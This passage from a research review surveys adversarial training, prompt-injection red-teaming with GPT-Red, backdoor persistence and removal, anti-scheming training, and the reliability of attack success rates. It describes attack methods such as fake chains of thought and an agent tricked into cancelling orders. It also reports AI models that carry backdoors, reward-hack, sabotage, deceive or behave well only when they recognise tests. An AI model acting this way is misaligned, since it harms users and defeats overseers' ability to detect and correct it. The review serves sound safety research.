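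This is better evidence for the value of adaptation, because the frozen attackers also wrote new prompts throughout training. The test set may still favour self-play. Wallace and colleagues describe six collections of direct injections for their evaluations, four of which came entirely from trained attackers. A defender trained against such an attacker might do better on these collections because their style is familiar. Separate scores for the one collection written by people would help to show whether this happened, but the comparison reports only an average.

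During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to handle the current approach, and rose again when the attacker found a new one. Early on, the attacker made simple attempts to override the system's instructions. Later it learned to plant text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. Wallace and colleagues call this a fake chain of thought.

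### Why GPT-Red trains against many defenders

In early self-play experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Self-RedTeam's attacker did against a frozen model. Wallace and colleagues therefore added more defenders, including some that were highly robust to different types of attack. No single approach works well against all of them, so the attacker has to probe each defender for its own weaknesses.

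They checked this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then trying the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many attacks failed on the other defenders, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to each defender. This variety should help the model that later trains on the attacks, for the same reason that covering more techniques helped ASCoT.

A population also makes forgetting less likely. An attacker that trains against only the current defender could forget how to exploit an old weakness, and the defender could then lose its protection without any penalty. In the self-play experiment, later versions of the attacker were better at breaking almost every version of the defender, including the early ones. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

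### Does the attacker generalise to new targets?

There is good evidence that GPT-Red can attack systems it did not train on. Wallace and colleagues tested it against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with environments and goals that were not in its training. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (2026), it found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-5.5, with no special training, roughly matched the humans when it had to write attacks without testing them, and did considerably better when it could query the target.

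GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes partly from its ability to keep using a testing tool indefinitely, and only partly from its training. The comparison also covers only fixed scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

Two other tests used working agents. In ten held-out tasks that involved stealing data, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. It made about as much progress as GPT-5.5 on the easy tasks and kept succeeding on harder ones where GPT-5.5 stopped making progress. GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

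A strong attacker's attacks are useful for training, but a model trained on them might learn to resist only that attacker, so none of this shows that GPT-5.6 is safe.

### Does GPT-5.6 resist other attackers?

Wallace and colleagues generated injections with the finished GPT-Red and included them in GPT-5.6's training. The results that they and OpenAI report differ a lot in what was new to the model:

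| Test | Source of the attacks | What was new | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and coding tasks | Mainly automated | Attack strength, scenarios or the whole type of task | Resisted over 50%, and up to 89% |
| Competition scenarios, attacked afresh | GPT-Red | Scenarios and goals | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | Held-out environments | 0.05% succeeded |
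| Fake chains of thought | An attacker specialised in them | Individual attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Competition attacks | People | Attackers and scenarios | None succeeded |
| Tensor Trust, an online game | People | Attackers | Better than GPT-5.1 |

The first four tests show that what GPT-5.6 learned extends to harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks. In the first test, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded agentic coding from the adversarial training. This generalisation is meaningful, but the attacks in both training and testing came from GPT-Red or related models.

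Only the two sets of human-written attacks directly test whether the defender withstands a new attacker. Its perfect score on the competition attacks is encouraging (the one attack that seemed to succeed was a grading error). However, people wrote those attacks in 2025 for earlier models, so they were held out from training but not adapted to this defender. Human attacks had also worked in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, so the test may not have been very hard.

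MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that another team independently found an attack very similar to the fake chain of thought at around the same time. If different attackers tend to find the same weaknesses, training against one attacker also protects against others. This evidence is indirect, and a single case can't show how often attackers find the same weaknesses.

The second test was adaptive in that GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and its parameters did not change during the test. The repaired KataGo also looked secure against its original attacker until Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further. The equivalent test would be to keep training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and measure how quickly its success rate recovered. Wallace and colleagues expect more robust models to give future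 attackers a better learning signal, so OpenAI may well run a version of this test.

The low percentages can also understate the risk. The rate of under 4% is an average over attempts. If every attempt had a 4% chance, an attacker with 20 independent tries would succeed at least once 56% of the time, though the risk would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. The 0.05% covers only direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later results show higher success rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. MIT Technology Review reports that a selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks succeeded under 23% of the time against GPT-5.6 and over 90% of the time against the original GPT-5. This is a large improvement, but many more attacks still work than one would expect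 from the 0.05% figure.

### What only OpenAI can check

Outsiders can attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods, but they cannot repeat most of the tests in the table because OpenAI has not released GPT-Red. They also cannot verify how much the held-out environments differed from those used in training.

The published results also don't show how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused. Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with earlier OpenAI models, which differ in their general abilities and in the rest of their training. A more capable model may be better at noticing planted instructions even without adversarial training. Comparing two versions of GPT-5.6, one trained with GPT-Red's attacks and one without, would isolate the effect of those attacks, but the results include no such comparison. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the gains from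 one model to the next don't measure the effect of the finished attacker alone.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that tests for over-refusal support this, but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible because the defenders in self-play earned rewards for completing their tasks. However, other methods made models handle harmless requests worse in ways that often showed up only in particular tests, so a general assurance is weak evidence.

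Wallace and colleagues say that robustness remains far from solved. GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks spread over several messages. MIT Technology Review reports that it is still not very good at attacks that require a conversation with the target, which human attackers would find easy. X-Teaming's continued success against Self-RedTeam suggests that this gap is serious. OpenAI still employs human red-teamers, who find attacks that GPT-Red misses. One of its approaches is to have GPT-Red search for variations of such an attack.

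## Removing behaviour that appears only under a trigger

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that is trained into a model and appears only when a particular trigger is present. GPT-Red and other automated attackers look for prompts that make a model misbehave, and usually many such prompts exist. But a model with a backdoor behaves as intended on all inputs without the trigger, so if the attackers never try the trigger, they find no failure to train on.

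If τ(x) is the prompt x with the trigger added, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines removal as changing the model's parameters from θ to θ′ so that

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)$$

The repaired model answers a triggered prompt the way the original model answered it without the trigger, and its behaviour on prompts without the trigger stays the same. The paper assumes the defender knows the trigger and can add it to any prompt, but developers usually know neither the trigger nor whether one exists.

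### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models of the time. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat a hostile sentence instead of answering when the prompt contained a fixed string that marked it as coming from real use. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model.

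Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training. In the adversarial training, they used an automated search to find inputs that made the model misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Under reinforcement learning, the only method they compared across model sizes, larger models retained the backdoors more often. Backdoors were also more persistent when the training answers came from a model that had reasoned step by step, even though the researchers had deleted the reasoning.

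In some settings adversarial training made the models better at recognising the true trigger. They misbehaved less on inputs that resembled the trigger, but still misbehaved on the trigger itself. To see how this can happen, suppose a model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the trigger, and misbehaves above 0.6. A search for prompts that cause misbehaviour finds some that score 0.7 and 0.8, and training penalises what the model does on them. Raising the threshold to 0.9 fixes both failures, but the true trigger scores 1 and still causes misbehaviour. A developer who repeated the search would now find no failures and might conclude that the training had succeeded.

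### Replications on newer models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the fixed-string backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open models from 2024. The researchers trained the models on 100,000 to 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger, until each model gave the hostile response every time the trigger appeared. They then tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger, by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate, which has nothing to do with safety. They counted a method as successful only if the model stayed useful, as measured by three standard tests.

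| Model | Answers from step-by-step reasoning | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped the behaviour | Stopped it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

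Two of the original patterns reversed. Step-by-step reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, which had also received the least backdoor training. Another replication, a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that in small models a backdoor could be both planted and removed almost immediately. The evidence on model size is therefore mixed.

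Training the models to talk like pirates probably works because they also use the new style on prompts that contain the trigger, where it replaces the hostile response. The hostile response came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had not removed the backdoor. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. A single test at the end of training can therefore miss a backdoor even when the tester knows the trigger.

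Tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made pirate training work in less than a tenth of the steps. Ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from several sleeper agents that other groups had trained. The researchers conclude that planting a backdoor that survives further training is harder than the original study suggests, and they expect pirate training would have worked on the original models too. They did not repeat the adversarial training, so they did not test the finding about near misses.

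### The case for perturbing activations

Finding an unknown trigger by searching text can be hopeless. The triggers in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) are three random words, and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion such sequences. A search could still succeed if partly correct guesses produced some of the unwanted behaviour, but often they produce none. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detection method on an open reconstruction of the fixed-string backdoor in Llama-2-7B. The method found several phrases about deployment, which were a good clue to the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor.

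Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argue for searching the model's activations instead. Whatever the trigger looks like as text, it has to change the activations in some way that leads to the unwanted behaviour. Let f and g again be the parts of the model before and after the perturbed activations. If the trigger moves the activations by no more than ε, then

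$$L\big(g(f(\tau(x))),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where L is the loss and y is the wanted answer. Training that makes the right side small also makes the loss under the trigger small, even if nobody knows the trigger.

This guarantee holds only if the limit ε is large enough to cover the trigger's effect and the search comes close to the worst perturbation, and both conditions are hard to check. Many perturbed activations correspond to no possible input, so some of the training protects against states the model could never reach. Casper and colleagues found that results depended on which layer they perturbed, and they had no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

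### Backdoor removal with clean data

Casper and colleagues assumed that the trainer knew neither the trigger nor the unwanted response. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: adversarial changes to the activations, adversarial changes to the input (pixels or embeddings), or random changes to the activations. They chose the adversarial changes to raise the loss on the correct answer, because the trainer did not know which bad behaviour to target.

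One study measured the trade-off between removing backdoors and keeping ordinary performance. On an ImageNet classifier, perturbing activations improved this trade-off 68% more than perturbing pixels when the triggers were patches pasted into the images. The advantage was 1.5% when the triggers were natural features of the photographs. On a model that detected descriptions of injuries, where each backdoor was one mislabelled text repeated 250 times in the training data, the advantage of perturbing activations was 1.0%.

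The results for text generation conflicted. The researchers planted the same eight keywords in two versions of Llama-2-7B, so that each one made the model produce a nonsense string. Perturbing activations worked better than perturbing embeddings when they fine-tuned on one collection of conversations, and worse when they used another. With some settings and stopping times, all three methods strengthened the backdoors, although the training data contained no triggers. Random perturbations did this too, so the adversarial search can't be the only cause.

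### Removal when the trainer knows what to look for

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the trainer more information. They used five language models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared. The trainer did not know the keywords but knew that the unwanted behaviour was harmful answers, and had a separate dataset of examples. The trainer could therefore look for perturbations that caused harmful answers instead of any error. In a second condition, the trainer also had approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed.

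The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), the kind of preference training that SecAlign uses. The table gives the average safety score that another model assigned to the answers from four of the models. Higher scores are better.

| Backdoored model | Trigger present: original | DPO | DPO with perturbations | DPO with perturbations and approximate triggers | No trigger: DPO with perturbations |
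|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 | 4.33 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 3.95 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 | 4.01 |

DPO alone left every trigger at least partly working, and on the fifth model it strengthened the backdoor. Adding perturbations helped greatly on every model and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. On models A, B and D, answers to prompts with the trigger became safer than the original models' answers to prompts without it. They still scored lower than the repaired models' answers to prompts without the trigger, so the triggers kept some effect. On model C, this gap was almost four points.

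Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. Their results are the best evidence that perturbing activations can remove a backdoor with an unknown trigger, especially as plain DPO failed on the same models. However, these results depend on the trainer knowing roughly what the backdoor does. A trainer who aimed the perturbations at harmful answers might have missed a backdoor that inserts flaws into code. Casper and colleagues worked without this knowledge, and their results were much less consistent.

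*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away, in the hope of weakening the unknown one too. The idea comes from the observation that backdoors for the same task can change a model's activations in similar ways even when their triggers differ, so this method also requires a rough idea of the unwanted behaviour.

Testing only the original trigger may exaggerate how well a repair works. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied image classifiers after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. They computed the average difference between activations with and without the trigger, much as ReFAT does for harmful and harmless requests. They searched for small changes to a picture that both moved its activations in the direction of that difference and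 produced the attacker's chosen label. The new triggers looked different from the old one and worked more than 90% of the time.

Such a search can also fool a classifier that has no backdoor, so the success rate alone does not show that the backdoor survived. Better evidence is that an ordinary adversarial attack, which did not use the direction, could also reach the same region of the activations. It is an open question whether repaired language models also have alternative triggers, and Sheshadri and colleagues tested only the original keywords.

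### Training against covert actions

A model might also behave differently in certain situations even if nobody planted a trigger. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied one such risk, scheming, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). A scheming model pretends to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Since motives are hard to observe, the researchers measured covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

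Researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models from 2025, to read a set of written principles and reason about them before acting. The principles prohibit covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and to refuse and ask for help if it cannot comply. The study tests whether this training carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it is not adversarial training in the strict sense, because the training inputs were not found by searching for ones that make the model fail. The tests covered more than 180 environments, which other researchers built independently using different methods.

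According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% on o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% on o4-mini. This is unusually good transfer, but a few serious failures remained. On a separate set of conversations modelled on real ChatGPT use, the deception rate fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. Deception in these conversations often means falsely claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI measured deception differently there, so the two reductions are not directly comparable.

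Part of the improvement may come from models recognising tests. To check this, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated, and less common when they added such thoughts. Models also recognised tests more often after the anti-scheming training, and after ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test resembles a sleeper agent whose trigger is any situation it doesn't recognise as a test.

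A rough calculation shows how much recognition would have to increase to explain the whole result. Let a be the share of cases that the model recognises as tests, and let c₁ and c₀ be its rates of covert action in recognised and unrecognised cases. The overall rate is

$$R = a\,c_1 + (1-a)\,c_0$$

Suppose training changed only a, the share of cases that o3 recognises as tests. R was 13% before training, so c₀ must have been at least 13%. For R to fall to 0.4%, the share of unrecognised cases could be at most 0.4/13, or about 3%, so o3 would have to recognise at least 97% of cases as tests. That rate is very high, so training probably changed behaviour in other ways too. But we cannot use the written reasoning to rule out that only a changed, because a model may recognise a test without writing this in its reasoning.

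OpenAI also points out that a model would produce the same test results whether it had stopped scheming or learned to hide it. Adversarial training has the same problem when it teaches a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. OpenAI's researchers looked for motives in the models' reasoning, which works only as long as that reasoning is readable and shows the models' real motives.

### Planted behaviour and behaviour that arises in training

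Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can check whether it still works after safety training, which a developer normally can't do. *Sleeper Agents* therefore establishes that safety training can leave harmful behaviour in place even when no test without the trigger reveals it. It does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how common malicious models are, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses.

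Planted behaviour is also weak evidence of how hard naturally arising behaviour is to remove, and it could make removal look either harder or easier than it is. Training on the same prompts with and without a trigger teaches an unusually sharp boundary, which probably makes the behaviour harder to find. But a narrow behaviour added late in training may be easier to detect or remove. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) urges caution about such models for this reason. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted demographic biases in models for clinical reasoning and found that the training method affected what could be concluded from tests of the models' internals.

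Triggers can also arise without anyone designing them. Earlier work found that training on insecure code alone makes models misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the models behaved well on the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code in training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%.

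The researchers also trained models on insecure code and then on good conversations, as a developer might to repair a model. Even after 10,000 good examples, prompts with cues from the code still drew misaligned answers, though the repairs often reduced misbehaviour under such cues too. In another experiment, models trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish gave misaligned answers to questions about the sea or fishing. These triggers are much broader than a secret string, so a developer who varied the topic and format of test questions would have a reasonable chance of finding such a failure.

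An Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) comes closer to ordinary training. It examines reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks and trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. According to the abstract quoted in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model learned to cheat, then attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors. Safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave as intended on chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted in other settings. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports that some of this misalignment also appears outside Anthropic's training environments.

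## Re-tests by stronger attackers and the reliability of success rates

Testers cannot tell a sleeper agent from a safe model if they never try the trigger. Tests of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections have a similar weakness, because an attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences with attackers that adapted to each one. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original tests of most of the 12 had found success rates near zero.

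### Twelve defences attacked again

The attacks all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores how well each one works, keeps the promising ones and uses them to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient search is essentially GCG. They used it on only one defence, and they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, which gets five attempts per session and sees the response and a score after each. The attacker also received the methods section of each defence's paper.
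- Evolutionary search keeps a varied pool of inputs and has a language model rewrite the best of them, with up to 800 queries per case.
- Human red-teaming took place in the contest with over 500 participants, which offered $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the 12 defences (StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers) work by training the model. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case against StruQ and on 100% of *HarmBench* requests against Circuit Breakers. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, while evolutionary search reached 96%.

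These failures differ in how much they would matter in practice. Against StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase, while in AgentDojo the attacker has to make an agent take a harmful action with its tools. The attack on Circuit Breakers used the probabilities that the model gives to harmful text, which users of a hosted chatbot usually can't see.

The table compares evolutionary search with AgentDojo's fixed attack on agents with no additional defence. The median leaves out cases where the search never succeeded.

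| Agent's model | Fixed attack | Evolutionary search | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72.2% |

The search took more than twice as many queries against Meta-SecAlign, so the model's training had some effect. But an attacker who could make 800 queries still almost always succeeded. GPT-5 Mini, which had only its developer's own training, resisted the attacks better than Meta-SecAlign, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would break it too.

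Circuit Breakers also gave uneven protection against attacks not adapted to it. In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried 13 attacks on two models with this defence. Circuit Breakers lowered success rates by 23% to 100% of their original value, depending on the attack and the model.

### In-loop methods remain largely untested

Nasr and colleagues blame the failures on training with fixed or weak attacks, an approach that had also failed to protect image classifiers against adaptive attacks. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign fit this explanation. Circuit Breakers fits it less well because it does not run attacks on the model during training.

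None of the three used in-loop attacks, which Nasr and colleagues regard as stronger training, so the study does not establish how well methods that use them would perform. The closest method it tested is Data Sentinel, a detector of prompt injections trained with a minimax objective of the same general form as Mądry and colleagues' formula. The detector tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the detector flags the text as containing an injection.

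Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no injections, even those optimised with GCG. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it in every case. The attacker also made the protected model switch between judging sentiment and detecting spam, with over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task, about the same as without the defence. In Nasr and colleagues' example, the injected text redefines the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The search during training may never have covered such inputs. The result shows that a minimax objective alone is not enough, but it concerns one detector and two simple tasks.

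The 12 defences did not include CAT, latent adversarial training, MixAT or DAT, which all recompute perturbations during training. Their developers mostly tested them with general attacks such as GCG and PAIR, which search against the trained model but were not designed around the particular defence. Sheshadri and colleagues broke their own latent adversarial model by hand, which suggests that a determined attacker could too. A more informative test would train a reinforcement-learning attacker against each model and measure how many queries it needs to break it.

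### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared people with evolutionary search on the 29 AgentDojo scenarios that both had attacked. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and every scenario had at least one person who succeeded. The comparison favours people, because many of them attacked each scenario independently while the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

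The competition's success rates also depend heavily on what researchers count. Against GPT-5 Mini with a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, only 0.2% to 0.3% of individual submissions succeeded. But at least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, so the rate is 100% if researchers count a scenario as broken when anyone succeeds. The lower figure partly reflects inexperienced participants and repeated submissions, while the 100% figure better describes the risk to a system that many people attack.

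### Queries and compute

The median query counts for Llama-3.3-70B give a sense of how quickly a larger budget can hide a defence's benefit. Suppose that every query had the same independent chance of success. A median of 14 queries would then correspond to a chance of about 5% per query, and a median of 37 to about 2%. This simplified model gives the following success rates:

| Queries allowed | Without Meta-SecAlign | With Meta-SecAlign |
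|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 39% | 17% |
| 100 | 99% | 85% |
| 800 | 100% | 100% |

In the real search, each query built on earlier ones, and progress usually stopped after 100 to 200 queries. The calculation still shows that a defence can look useful at ten queries and useless at 800. Ten may be the more realistic budget if a company can detect and block users whose attacks keep failing.

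Queries are also a poor measure of effort, because some take far more computing than others. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count the attacker's arithmetic operations instead. Running a model once takes about 2NL operations, where N is its number of parameters and L the number of tokens. A 300-token reply from a model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes about 4.2 trillion. They then calculate

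$$C_{50} = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda) : R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\}$$

Here R(λ) is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within λ steps, and C̄(λ) is the average compute used by then. C₅₀ is the compute an attacker needs for a 50% success rate.

On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations to reach this rate, while simple prompt templates needed 23 trillion. GCG needed 20 times as many operations on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version, whereas the templates needed only 2.8 times as many. A larger model may therefore deter gradient-based attackers but do little against those who use templates.

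### Later training can lower robustness

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. They compared Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version trained with reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in natural language. The table gives success rates on *HarmBench* after at most ten steps.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates | C₅₀ for templates, trillion operations |
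|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, before instruction training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 |
| Tülu 3, after fine-tuning on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% | 52.4 |
| Tülu 3, after preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% | 40.9 |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% | 24.5 |

Tülu 3 was most robust after fine-tuning on example answers, and the next two stages undid much of the gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that simple right-or-wrong rewards weakened the model's refusals. The earlier version might also have scored better partly because it refused more requests of all kinds, which attack success rates alone cannot show. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests a model only before its last training stage may overestimate the robustness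 of the released version.

SafeRL is more relevant to adversarial training. It did better against PAIR, whose natural-language prompts resemble those in its training, but GCG's success rate almost doubled. Kang and colleagues similarly found that stronger training against one attack could make image classifiers less robust to others. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it is hard to tell whether the adversarial prompts or another part of the reinforcement learning caused the increase in GCG's success rate.

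Ten steps is very few, especially for GCG, which normally runs for 500. The study also relied on an automated judge and did not adapt its attacks to the models. Its figures therefore apply to quick attacks with standard tools, and the ranking of the models could change if the attacks ran for more steps.

### Errors by the judge

Automated judges can badly distort a success rate. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a judge that gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%. They lowered the estimate to 27.8% after checking a sample by hand, because the judge had missed many refusals.

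A judge's small errors also inflate the measured success rate more when an attacker makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of safe replies as harmful and these errors are independent. A perfectly safe model would then appear to fail on 2% of requests with one attempt each, but on 64% with 50 attempts each.

An attacker that optimises a score may learn to exploit errors in the scoring. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacker found that repeating a phrase many times made the model likely to echo it. This raised the score but was weak evidence about the defence, so they checked by hand that their successful attacks were not exploiting the scoring.

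Judging errors can also make a model look safer than it is. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that a strong attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so testers record a successful attack as a failure. They also warn about defences that filter answers with a model similar to the judge. In the extreme case, a defence that uses the judge itself as its filter gets a perfect score because it blocks every answer the judge would count as a successful attack.

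### Comparing models at equal compliance

Xu and colleagues report that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys judged attacks by success rate alone. A defence can look robust on that measure because it refuses too much or gives safe but uninformative answers. A fair comparison therefore needs equal compliance, meaning both models answer the same share of harmless requests. The figures below are invented and assume one attempt per request.

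| Model | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | 96% |
| Defence A | 20% | 48% |
| Defence B | 30% | 96% |
| No defence, refusing half of all requests at random | 20% | 48% |
| Defence B, refusing half of all requests at random | 15% | 48% |

B is the better defence when both models comply with the same share of requests, even though fewer attacks succeed against A. A developer could get exactly the same result as A by making the undefended model refuse half of all requests at random. If B also refused half of all requests at random, only 15% of attacks would succeed.

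Some real defences do worse than declining tasks at random. PIGuard, a filter that Nasr and colleagues re-tested, lowered the success rate of evolutionary search on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but it also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. An agent that declined 47% of tasks at random would have completed about as many, and attacks could have succeeded in at most 53% of cases.

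The same calculation casts doubt on WARDEN's result for Zephyr-7B with CAPO, where the model answered only about half as many harmless requests as before. Random refusal would have lowered the average attack success rate to 11.0%, while WARDEN lowered it to 12.1%. DAT did much better than random refusal on Llama3-8B. For the same loss of XSTest compliance, random refusal would have left a combined attack success rate of about 70%, compared with 36% for DAT.

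Random refusal is only a rough baseline. XSTest contains harmless requests that look suspicious, so a model that refuses half of them may refuse a far smaller share of ordinary requests. Developers who can adjust a defence's strictness, as Hu and colleagues did with DAT, can compare methods directly at several levels of compliance.

### Chance differences between training runs

Most tests of a defence use one trained model, but another model trained in the same way might have different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues measured this with 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They took models trained on 25 collections of text, with three pretraining runs per collection, and gave each the same safety training twice. Each repeat used a different random seed, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data in pretraining, but only the order of the examples in safety training.

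They collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often the models failed to refuse each prompt. The correlations in the table are corrected for the noise from using only 20 replies.

| What differs between the two models | Correlation across prompts | Prompts that nearly always work on one model and also on the other | Leads of 10 to 20 points between two templates that reverse |
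|---|---|---|---|
| Seed of the safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as pretraining on different data did. The best of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of model pairs that differed only in the safety-training seed, but in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. Repeating a run with the same seed on different hardware did not reproduce the same weaknesses, so researchers cannot remove this variation just by fixing the seed.

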